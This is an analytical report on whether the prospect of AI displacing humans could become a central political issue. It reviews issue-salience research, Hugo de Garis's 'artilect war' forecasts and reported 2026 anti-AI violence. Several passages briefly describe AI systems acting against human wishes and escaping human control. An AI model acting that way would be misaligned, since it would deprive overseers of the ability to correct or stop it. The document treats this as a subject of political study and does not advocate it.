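# Will AI and human dominance become a central political issue? Public, media and political attention

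## The question, and how attention to an issue is measured

Species dominance is the computer scientist Hugo de Garis's term for the question of whether humans should build machines with artificial intelligence (AI) that could displace them as the most powerful beings on Earth. In 1989 he predicted that this question would dominate the politics of the twenty-first century. The question here is whether the prospect of displacement could become a central political issue, one that parties fight over and voters base their choices on, as has happened with immigration and abortion. Whether such machines are possible, and how they would behave, are questions for computer scientists and philosophers.

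Whether machines will take over is a separate question from whether that possibility will become a central political issue. Machines might take over without this ever having decided an election, because the change came too fast or because voters were more concerned about prices. Voters could also spend twenty years arguing about a takeover that never happens. We therefore can't infer much about politics from evidence of what AI can do, or anything about what AI will do from polls.

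"Displacement" also covers at least four prospects, and a poll question about whether people worry about AI combines them all. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop or correct them, though this need not kill anyone. Human extinction means that everyone dies, which could happen without loss of control, since people could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen. In deliberate succession, which is closest to de Garis's question, some people knowingly build humanity's successors or hand power to them, perhaps because they think superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would be a worthy heir. In economic displacement, the mildest of the four, machines take over paid work but obey their owners, and humans continue to govern.

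Some of these prospects are much more likely than others to become political issues. A worker who loses a job to software has a grievance now, a representative to write to and perhaps a union, whereas human extinction is a possible future harm. Electricity bills and land disputes linked to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, also enter politics much more easily than extinction does. A rise in political attention to AI may therefore come entirely from these more immediate issues rather than from fear of rule by machines.

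### Salience, concern and opinion

Salience is how much an issue occupies people's minds and affects their choices. Concern is weaker, and only requires that a person agree, when asked, that something is a risk. Opinion is being for or against something, such as a ban on building superintelligence.

People can be concerned about an issue and hold an opinion on it while giving it little thought. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) described a friend with cancer who has about one chance in three of dying from it. When asked, the friend reports fear (concern), and she prefers effective treatment to nothing (opinion). But she seldom thinks about the illness and has not changed her life because of it, so its salience is low. Fiske compared the friend to the average American and the cancer to nuclear war. In the surveys she reviewed,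 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet most people rarely thought about nuclear war and did nothing about it beyond voicing support for the freeze. Most people could likewise call AI dangerous in a poll but rarely think about the danger or act on it.

Political scientists do not always mean the same thing by "salience". In *A review of public issue salience*, Dennison (2019) complained that the concept remains underspecified and at times contradictory. Some scholars use it for the attention an issue gets from important political actors, and others for its importance to an individual, a distinction that *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* draws explicitly. Most writers agree that salience is relative. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison write in Good Authority (2024), a political science publication, that people have limited time and attention, so an economic crisis can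 push immigration out of voters' minds even when nothing about immigration has changed.

Researchers usually distinguish between the public agenda, the media agenda and the policy agenda, which are the issues that citizens, news organisations and officials are paying attention to at a given time. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) noted that most research on these agendas since 1972 has compared only the news media's ranking of issues with the public's. The three agendas can differ. For example, officials can write rules for a technology that few voters think about, and newspapers can cover it every day without changing how their readers vote.

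### Open-ended questions

The standard way to measure the public agenda is to ask people an open-ended question about the most important problem, without offering a list of answers. George Gallup developed the question in the 1930s, and in May Gallup (2026) worded it as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents have to think of the issue unaided, which is close to what salience means. In 2025 Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries for their country's biggest problem. The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

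The results of open-ended questions depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. In Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), a survey of 2,000 registered American voters, the economy came first with 29%. A combined category of Iran (12%), foreign policy (10%) and war (3%) came second with 25%. Counted separately, Iran would have been only slightly ahead of politics, at 10%. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted individual terms, and even the most common, inflation, was mentioned by only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents. An answer like "robots taking our jobs" could be counted under AI, technology or unemployment, and that choice determines whether AI appears in the results at all.

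The wording also directs people to one country and the present, which makes it a poor fit for a danger that is global and mostly in the future. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, gave American adults one of four wordings at random. Under the standard wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment, and 1% named global warming or the environment. Among those asked instead for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nothing were done to stop it, 10% named the economy and 25% the environment, the most common answer. A further experiment, with twelve wordings and 3,486 people, measured the effect of each change separately. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 percentage points, asking about the future by 6, and adding the condition that nothing is done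 by 2.

The standard question could be missing worry about losing control to AI in the same way, though it may not be, since nuclear weapons rose only from 0% to 2% in the four-wording experiment. It is also not entirely clear what the future-oriented wording measures. Yeager and colleagues treated the answers as priorities, and in a companion telephone survey 76% of Americans wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such problems. But wanting effort when an interviewer asks is only an opinion, and Fiske's friend would have said the same about her treatment. The standard wording probably comes closer to measuring what people have in mind when they vote.

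### Wlezien's objection

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003) raised a more basic difficulty in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. He argued that the phrase "most important problem" mixes importance with being a problem. An issue is important to a voter if it carries weight when she judges a candidate, and it is a problem if she is not getting what she wants. If $I$ is the importance of an issue and $P$ is the gap between what she wants and what she gets from policy or events, her answer to the survey is the issue with the largest product $I \times P$.

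Suppose a voter gives loss of control to AI a score of 0.9 for importance but only 0.1 for problem status, because it hasn't happened yet. She gives inflation 0.5 on both. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.09 for AI and 0.25 for inflation, so she tells the interviewer "inflation", even though she considers AI almost twice as important.

Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup's American data for 1973 to 2000. He measured the state of the economy with an index of leading economic indicators, and foreign threat with the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. Together the two measures accounted for about 73% of the variance in mentions of the economy, just under 60% for foreign affairs, and about 68% for all other problems. When the economy got worse, people named foreign and other problems less often, even with foreign threat held constant. Twenty-eight annual readings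 from one country are too few to make the exact percentages reliable, but the pattern is what one would expect from a question that makes issues compete for a single place.

The part of the answers that the two gauges did not explain might still have reflected importance. If so, Congress should have followed public opinion on defence spending more closely in years when many people named defence. Wlezien found no reliable sign of this in the raw answers, and only a faint one after he removed the part that the gauges explained. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much either. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* and found the answers strikingly similar.

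A share near zero for AI does not prove that people think loss of control is unimportant, because a disaster that has not happened ranks low as a current problem. A rising share may also reflect only a fall in inflation. Confusing importance with being a current problem matters less here than it would in a study of what people value, because an issue that voters find important but not currently a problem puts little pressure on anyone in office.

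### Lists, news counts, searches and votes

A closed-list question names the issues and asks people to rate or choose among them. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, offers around 14 issues and asks for the two that matter most to the respondent's country. Such questions can produce very high figures. *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape* (Dennison and Kriesi, 2023) reports that over 80% of Germans chose immigration in 2016, up from less than 10% two years earlier. These figures are not comparable with Gallup's, because people given two choices and a list will pick issues they would not have thought of unprompted, and they cannot pick an issue that the list leaves out.

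Rating scales have a different weakness in that respondents can call every issue very important. The ratings also may not predict much. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 and found that voters did not give more weight to the issues they rated as important when judging candidates, though in theory they should.

Counts of news stories measure the media agenda, and researchers sometimes use them to estimate the public agenda. *How to measure public demand for policies when there is no appropriate survey data* estimated demand for climate policy between 1995 and 2010 by counting the political claims that non-governmental groups made in the news. It found that this count matched the available survey and search data well enough to be used in their place. But a count cannot show whether editors influenced their readers'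 priorities or responded to them. A further problem with AI is that stories about product launches, share prices and warnings of extinction all count equally.

Search data record what people look up when no interviewer is present. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, note that the data arrive immediately, go back to 2004, and catch attitudes that people would hide from a pollster. They still advise "healthy skepticism" and further evidence wherever possible. The best check against surveys is Mellon (2014), *Internet Search Data and Issue Salience*, which compared weekly American searches with Gallup's open-ended question and found that the searches could track the salience of four issues, which were fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. AI is harder to track than any of these because it is also a product, and someone who types "AI" into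 Google may want help with a cover letter. The teaching guide *Google trends* warns of a similar problem, in which searches for "jobs" are confused with searches for "steve jobs".

Votes are direct evidence of political choices, but poor evidence of the reasons for them. A candidate who wants to restrain AI also has a party, a position on taxes and an opponent, and she may win for reasons unrelated to AI. If the rival candidates agree about AI, even a voter who cares about nothing else cannot show that on the ballot.

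### Three working tests

Political science has no agreed line between central and minor issues. This report uses three tests of its own, and readers who prefer stricter or looser ones can apply them to the same evidence.

1. About 10% of people name the issue on an open-ended importance question, and go on doing so for many months.
2. Major parties take opposed positions on it.
3. It has a measurable effect on how people vote or on who governs.

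Ten per cent is roughly the level that the most prominent non-economic dispute of 2009 reached. In the surveys that Yeager and colleagues ran that autumn, while Congress was fighting over the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, health care stood at 11 to 12% on the standard question, second only to the economy. The share also has to last, because the German figures on immigration show that salience gained within two years can be lost as quickly. And the answers have to be about human dominance. If layoffs and electricity bills carried AI past 10%, AI would have become a central issue, but species dominance would be no closer to becoming one.

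The requirement of opposed parties is there because de Garis predicted a conflict, and a consensus would not be one, even if people were anxious. The requirement will seem too strict to some readers, since a country can treat a war or an epidemic as its most urgent business while its parties mostly agree.

An effect on votes is the hardest of the three to establish, but Dennison and Kriesi offer a model. Across 28 European countries from 2005 to 2019, attitudes to immigration policy hardly moved, while the share of people who called immigration one of the most important issues swung widely, and the radical right's vote share rose when that share did. In data on individuals, people who named immigration were also more likely to switch to a radical right party, even after controlling for their views on policy. These findings are correlational, but they are much better evidence of an effect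 on votes than voters' own ratings of what matters to them.

An issue can also meet one test and fail another. Issue publics, the political science term for small groups who care intensely about one subject, vote, donate and protest on it out of proportion to their numbers. Kustov and Dennison, writing for Good Authority, credit such groups with blocking American gun control measures that have majority support in polls. If a few per cent of voters chose candidates on AI alone, they could change who governs even while the share of people naming AI in open-ended questions stayed far below 10%.

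## The prediction that species dominance would dominate politics

The English writer Samuel Butler expected machines to displace humans long before de Garis did. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, so people were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth". He thought the machines would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and would mostly treat them kindly. He then called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found such a war impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is unclear how seriously he meant this, and he later used the idea in his satire *Erewhon* (1872).

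The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He said we should at some stage expect the machines "to take control", and he foresaw opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. *Mocking AI Panic*, a commentary from around 2015, quotes him as calling the prospect of machines taking control "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and placing it within the next thousand years.

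Neither man worked out how voters or parties would respond, but de Garis did. He predicted that people would fight one another over whether to build the machines at all.

### The articles of 1989 and 1990

De Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, networks of simulated neurons that a program improves by mutation and selection. In his 1989 *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?*, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one generation, and that researchers would know how to use them within two. He thought it likely that one question would then dominate global politics: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called for a world conference on the subject.

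He called the machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989, he used the term only for machines that can redesign themselves until humans no longer understand them, which excludes clever machines that always obey. Nobody could then be sure that an artilect would stay friendly.

De Garis expected the decision on whether to allow such machines to be made between 2009 and 2039, 20 to 50 years after he wrote. He doubted that a world government would exist by then to enforce a ban, and he thought armed forces would refuse to stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". He predicted two factions: the Cosmists, who would argue that humanity has a moral duty to start the next phase of evolution, and the "Terras" (later Terrans), who would insist that humans stay dominant on Earth. He considered sending the Cosmists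 to a distant planet to build their machines there, but thought some Terrans would object even to that, because the machines might come back.

The 1990 article has almost nothing on how ordinary people would come to care. It goes straight from a growing number of specialists who think artilects are possible to a planetary conflict.

### The sequence

De Garis described the stages in between in a 2001 book manuscript, *The Artilect War*, and again, more briefly, in a 2008 paper with the same title. Put together, the two texts give this sequence:

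1. Companies sell household robots, and each year's model is smarter than the last. Owners replace them as people replaced personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and the industry becomes the world's largest.
2. Owners notice that the gap between robot and human intelligence is closing. They ask whether the robots will overtake them, whether anyone can stop this, and what would happen to humans as the "Number 2 species".
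3. The debate spreads from technologists to the general public. Journalists and priests take it up, and national politicians follow once it is popular enough to be safe.
4. Political parties form along the lines of three camps: Cosmists for building artilects, Terrans against, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
5. Alarm turns to panic. People assassinate the heads of "brain builder" companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
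6. The Terrans, afraid that they will soon be too weak to win, seize the world government and start to exterminate the other two camps. The Cosmists have armed themselves in anticipation, and billions of people die.

He estimated the war's death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are far too few to support such a curve. But his claim about politics does not depend on the war, because the question would already dominate politics once large parties had formed around it.

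In de Garis's account, both main camps have arguments that could attract followers. Cosmists see humans as short-lived creatures on a minor planet, and building artilects as almost a religion. Economic and military competition would also favor them. Terrans reply that any risk of extermination is too high, that machines produced by artificial evolution are too complex to predict, and that the builders are gambling with other people's lives. In 2001 de Garis wrote that he was publicly a Terran, because he wanted to raise the alarm, but privately a Cosmist.

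The longer text of 2001 also contains a condition that the short 2008 paper leaves out. De Garis wrote there that mass rejection of smarter machines would come only after a harmful incident, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots getting out of control. Until then, because people adapt and a constant threat loses its force, the public would grudgingly accept the machines despite some unease. In the 2008 paper, steady progress is enough to cause the political crisis. The 2001 version seems more plausible, since people get used to most things that improve a little every year.

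### The premises, and the audience votes

The sequence needs visible progress to create attention and high stakes to create strong passions. De Garis argued that because countries fought past wars for their own survival, people would feel even more strongly when all of humanity was at stake. His argument ignores how likely and how near people think the danger is. Nuclear war also threatened everyone, yet Fiske found that most Americans in the 1980s seldom thought about it. Very high stakes may strongly affect a few people but have no effect on the average voter.

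His third premise, for which he had some data, is that opinion splits evenly. At the end of his talks he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe humanity out. The votes usually split about 50/50, ranging from 60/40 to 40/60, though he had expected about 10% to vote Cosmist and 90% Terran. In the 2008 paper he concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

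The votes cannot show what a population thinks, because the voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines. Suppose de Garis's first guess was right, and a town of 10,000 adults has 1,000 Cosmists and 9,000 Terrans. If 9% of the Cosmists and 1% of the Terrans attended, the audience would have 90 of each and the vote would be 50/50. Similar results from many audiences don't solve this problem, since each talk may have attracted the same kind of person. The audiences also voted after hearing de Garis, so the result partly measures the effect of his talk. The paper gives neither the number of talks nor the number of voters. The proper test is to survey representative samples, and a later section covers such surveys.

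Even if the population did split evenly, that would not by itself imply bitterness. De Garis noticed that most people in his audiences were, like him, "highly ambivalent". An audience of ambivalent people will also divide about 50/50, without forming hostile camps.

He was not consistent about the premise either. In the 2001 manuscript he reports the even votes, then predicts that most people will side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is so powerful, and that probably every country will adopt Terran policies. The politics would then differ from those in the 2008 paper, because if nearly everyone opposes artilects, the main parties have no reason to disagree about them, and the conflict is between governments and a small group of builders working in secret. Under the three tests above, the issue could then reach 10% in open-ended questions and still fail the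 requirement that major parties take opposed positions.

### Objections from his colleagues

Many of de Garis's fellow researchers expected a sudden take-off, in which machines of human-level intelligence improve themselves so fast that they quickly leave humans behind. He conceded in 2001 that this would make the debate "irrelevant", because the machines would decide the matter before people did. The sequence of events he predicted requires decades in which machines are intelligent enough to frighten voters but not yet able to escape human control. He assumed there would be decades because he thought researchers would have to decipher the brain piece by piece, though he admitted that he might be wrong. Today's leading AI systems learn mainly from text and other data, and nobody had to decipher the brain first. His reason for expecting slow progress is therefore much weaker now, although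 progress may still be slow for other reasons.

Others thought that merging with machines would remove the conflict, since there would be no separate species to fear. De Garis called this naive because people would merge at different speeds. He also calculated that an implant the size of a grain of sugar would have so much more computing power than the brain around it that Terrans would see its owner as an artilect in disguise. His objection about speed seems right, because an expensive or frightening implant would, at least at first, divide people into those who had it and those who didn't.

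### Household robots, or chatbots?

In 2001 de Garis imagined that in about ten years millions of people would own robots for cleaning, teaching, babysitting and companionship. Chatbots, rather than household robots, brought AI to the public's attention in the 2020s.

Although de Garis was wrong about the machines' physical form, part of his 2001 account fits chatbots rather well. He described "conversation machines" that start as amusing toys people joke about, then speak and understand much better a few years later.

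The difference matters for politics because progress in software is harder to see than progress in a robot that walks around the kitchen. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not notice that the new version is much better at mathematics. People may also notice other things about AI before its intelligence. In *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*, The Indian Express reported that the public anger of April 2026 was about lost jobs, misinformation, the power of a few companies, military contracts and environmental harm, and that protesters usually targeted corporate offices and data centres. Progress in AI did attract attention, as de Garis expected, but much of it went to these grievances rather than to the question of which species should rule.

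### From specialists to the public

The debate spread more slowly than he predicted. In 2001 he expected intellectuals to be debating artilects vigorously well before 2010, and the general public to join within a few years. By his own account, the debate in 2008 was still largely confined to technologists, and most philosophers had not heard of it.

A later forecast appears in Danaylov (2012), *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the web page for an interview. According to its biographical note, de Garis believed that species dominance "should be mainstream" by 2014. He based this on two Hollywood films on the theme, one due in 2013 for which he was technical consultant, and another, *Robopocalypse*, that Steven Spielberg was planning.

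*Mocking AI Panic* recounts that in 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the Huffington Post that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. Defenders of the forecast can cite this article as evidence that specialists had brought the question to the media, but it does not show that citizens, let alone political parties, had taken it up.

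### Parties

For the forecast to come true as de Garis meant it, parties that exist because of this question must compete for power. No such party governs any major country in late 2026. A party with a few hundred members would satisfy his wording but would be little evidence that the issue is central. Existing parties could also take opposite sides, which would fulfill a weaker version of his prediction. The section on the 2025 and 2026 elections covers the evidence on that.

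Recognisable camps exist outside party politics. The campaign group PauseAI wants to halt the development of advanced AI, which makes it roughly Terran. Ben Zweibelson, a strategist at the U.S. Space Command, sorts the debate into three competing "AI tribes". But de Garis expected people who write about AI to divide into tribes before the public joined the debate.

His own argument about military competition is also a reason to think parties might not divide. He thought neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead, so Cosmism would become entrenched in both defence ministries. If so, any party that hopes to govern has a strong reason to favour building artilects, and opponents would find themselves outside the main parties.

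### Violence

The recorded events that come closest to the prediction took place on 10 April 2026. At about 3:40 that morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas and say he was carrying an anti-AI document that named several executives.

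Investigators and reporters attribute to him a motive close to the Terran one. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes his online essay "A Eulogy for Man", which compares the arrival of advanced AI to the conquest of one civilisation by a stronger one and praises people who kill for their ideas. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. By 8 July no court had tested the evidence on what he did or why. A judge had only set a date for a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health.

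Other incidents fit the prediction less well. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car reportedly fired a shot at the same house, but nobody has confirmed a connection. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes a surge of threats against AI companies and how executives are reconsidering their personal security, much as de Garis expected leading researchers to need bodyguards. One man in the article allegedly threatened the children of employees at Anthropic, another AI company, as punishment for a supposed theft, which is a private grievance unrelated to species dominance.

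All this is weak evidence for de Garis's prediction. IBTimes UK notes that violence tied directly to opposition to AI remains rare, and the Journal's reporters count one serious attempt at harm. De Garis predicted that a general panic would lead to assassinations and sabotage, but a single attacker can act without one. Executives in other industries face violence too. In late 2024 a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, and that killing did not show that humanity was dividing into warring camps over health insurance.

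No one has shown that the attack came from an organised movement, either. In June the police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a woman who had asked the suspect's hotel for a late checkout on his behalf, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the man had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, that a moderator had warned him about one of them, and that he had no other part in the group.

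De Garis expected parties to form first, then their rhetoric to become more heated, and then violence to follow. PauseAI, by contrast, warned that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone and violently if they have no way to act on those fears peacefully. On that view, attacks are a sign that politics has not taken up the issue, and a party that represented worried people might make attacks rarer. One case is not enough to show which view is right.

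### De Garis in 2026

De Garis has not abandoned the prediction. Ford's *Hugo de Garis* summarises an undated interview in which de Garis says that AI will become a central political issue once people can see it approaching human level. He also recommends merging with machines so that humans stay useful, though he earlier scorned merging as a way to avoid conflict. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a post from June 2026, summarises a separate 90-minute interview. In it he is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions, doubts that humans can keep control of self-improving machines, and is still torn between the two camps.

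According to that summary, the question of whether to build artilects "may become" the defining political and moral problem of the century. He called this likely in 1989 and wrote in 2008 that it would happen. The summary's writer may have chosen the weaker wording. His original window for the decision runs until 2039, so the missed dates of 2010 and 2014 are evidence against his timing more than against the prediction itself.

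## Theories of how issues gain and lose attention

De Garis assumed that steady progress in machine intelligence would be enough to make species dominance a public question. Research on political attention gives this assumption little support. Interest in a problem often rises or falls sharply while the problem barely changes, and some serious problems never attract much interest. The main theories of why this happens come from American work published between the 1970s and the 1990s. Some deal with what citizens think about and others with what Congress or the parties do, so several could be right at once.

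### What the news does to people's priorities

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested the idea that people learn from the news which issues matter. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to list the main things the government should deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also counted the political stories in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all the town's political news, keeping prominent stories separate from minor ones.

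The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost exactly. The study sorted the main issues into five categories: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For single outlets it ranged from 0.30 for the weekly magazines to 0.96 for the newspaper that matched voters most closely.

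These figures rest on only five data points, one for each heading. They also compare voters as a group with the media as a group, so they can't show that someone who read more about crime became more worried about it. McCombs and Shaw accepted that correlations do not prove influence, and they considered two other explanations. The first was that voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events. They replied that few voters could observe national politics except through the media, which is convincing for foreign policy but less so for law and order, since people can see for themselves whether their street is safe. The second was that editors might have been giving readers what they wanted. They replied that earlier research had found that journalists and audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy.

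Later work filled some of these gaps. In an overview of the field, McCombs counts more than 300 published studies documenting the influence. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) addressed the problem of cause with experiments in which the researchers decided what viewers saw.

Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that news coverage has less influence on opinion about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those people experience in their own lives. He found that television news influenced opinion about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about unemployment or the cost of living. People learn about prices when they shop, whether or not the news covers them. Zucker also argued that the influence is greatest when an issue is new to the media.

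Loss of control to AI is about as unobtrusive as an issue can be, because nobody has experienced it. If Zucker is right, news coverage should largely determine whether people think about it, and each additional year of coverage should have less effect than the one before. By contrast, people affected by layoffs or electricity bills notice them without news coverage. People learn something about AI from using chatbots, but very little about whether humans could lose control of it.

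Agenda-setting research treats the news as given, though, and so it leaves open why editors would keep covering a danger that has not arrived.

### Competition for a limited space

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media, each with a finite carrying capacity. A front page has room for a handful of stories, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings in a year. Success in one arena helps in the others, because a hearing produces news stories and the stories create demand for another hearing. Attention to a problem stops growing when the arenas are full, when a rival problem takes up the space, or when the problem no longer seems dramatic.

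The severity of a problem therefore does not determine how much attention it gets. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article that applies the model to blogs, lists some factors that matter. Campaigners need to present their claims dramatically and keep finding fresh angles in current events, because audiences tire of the same message. Political and economic conditions also favour some problems over others. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna (2015) on the steep hierarchy that results, in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

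Hilgartner and Bosk proposed a model and suggested ways to test it, but their paper, unlike McCombs and Shaw's, was not based on a dataset. The model implies that the prospect of machines taking over, a slow and uncertain risk, is dramatic enough to get into the news but much harder to keep there. The tenth warning from an eminent scientist is less newsworthy than the first, and a danger that develops over decades produces few new events to report.

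In this model, a problem can also stay prominent while its meaning changes through successive waves of definition. AI could remain in the news for years as editors and campaigners shift their focus from extinction to jobs and then to data centres. A count of stories about "AI" would show steady attention even if the question of human dominance had dropped out early.

### Is worry limited too?

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) made the stronger claim that people have a finite pool of worry, so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. If she is right, a recession or a war would make people less afraid of AI as well as less likely to mention it.

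Open-ended questions about the most important problem cannot test the claim that people have a limited amount of worry. Suppose a woman rates her worry about inflation at 6 out of 10 and her worry about AI at 5. Prices then jump, and her worry about inflation rises to 9. Her worry about AI falls to 2 if her total worry is fixed at 11, but stays at 5 if there is no such limit. In both cases she answers "inflation" when asked for the most important problem. Wlezien's finding that Americans named other problems less often when the economy got worse is therefore consistent with either account.

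Testing the hypothesis requires people to rate each worry separately before and after a shock. The Covid-19 pandemic was such a shock, and the results mostly went against the hypothesis. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in 2019 and in June 2020 and found little decline in their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), including Weber, found evidence that attention is limited but not that worry is. This fits the distinction between salience and concern. A crisis elsewhere would probably reduce public attention to AI and news coverage of it without making people think AI is safe, so a fall in mentions of AI during a recession would be poor evidence that people had been reassured.

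### Downs's cycle

Hilgartner and Bosk explain why problems displace one another. The economist Anthony Downs had earlier argued that public interest also collapses from within, as people find out what a solution would cost them. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a cycle of five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
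2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarmed discovery. Alarm comes with enthusiasm, because politicians are under pressure to claim that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be very expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups, often because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit millions of people.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others suppress the subject because it feels threatening, and others are bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
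5. In the post-problem stage, interest returns only in occasional bursts. The agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm usually survive, though, so the issue gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Downs's example of the third stage was the car. Growing use of cars causes congestion and smog, but it also gives millions of people mobility they do not want to lose.

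Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three traits. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Poverty has all three. According to the conservative blog Power Line, Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most. This is consistent with pollution lacking the first trait, since it affects nearly everybody.

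Loss of control fits some of these traits better than others. It fits the one about benefits well, because a serious attempt to prevent it might require people to give up useful products and companies to give up profits. It does not fit the one about a suffering minority, because nobody is suffering from it now and everyone might if it happened. The subject is exciting enough to have supplied film plots for decades, but a film can hold people's attention without changing what they ask of a government. Downs's account still suggests how interest could collapse. A frightening event would produce alarm and promises of quick action, but voters would then learn what they would have to give up under a ban or a long delay, and they would turn to something else. Layoffs fit the theory better, since they hurt a minority while other people enjoy cheaper services.

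Downs based the cycle on his own impressions rather than systematic data. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, says the cycle roughly matches Gallup's surveys, where economic conditions are a perennial concern and almost everything else comes and goes. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea more rigorously. Peters and Hogwood classified 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 by whether the government had started a new body, replaced an old one or abolished one without replacement. They took bursts of such changes as a sign of political attention.

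Reorganisation had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s (which run to mid-1982 in Peters and Hogwood's tables). Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's open-ended question in 79 polls. Of the 12 areas they could match, reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven, in the decade after it in four, and before it only in social welfare. Decades are a coarse unit, but this is the order one would expect if governments respond to public concern.

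Their other finding supports the more hopeful part of Downs's account. In the five areas where they reported a clear before-and-after difference, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This evidence is limited because the data begin in 1933, so for defence and foreign affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, the "before" period is only seven years of the 1930s. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but showed almost no increase, with 16 changes before its peak and an average of about 16 a decade afterwards.

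Public support can also outlast attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from answers to open-ended questions about the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up. If mentions of AI later fall, majorities might likewise still support regulation, but the fall would count against species dominance as a central issue on the first of the three tests.

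### Waiting for a window

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues gain attention within government rather than among the public. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, he described three streams that usually develop separately. The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials see as problems. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have been working on, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes the public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when the three come together, and a measure that had no chance the year before can become law.

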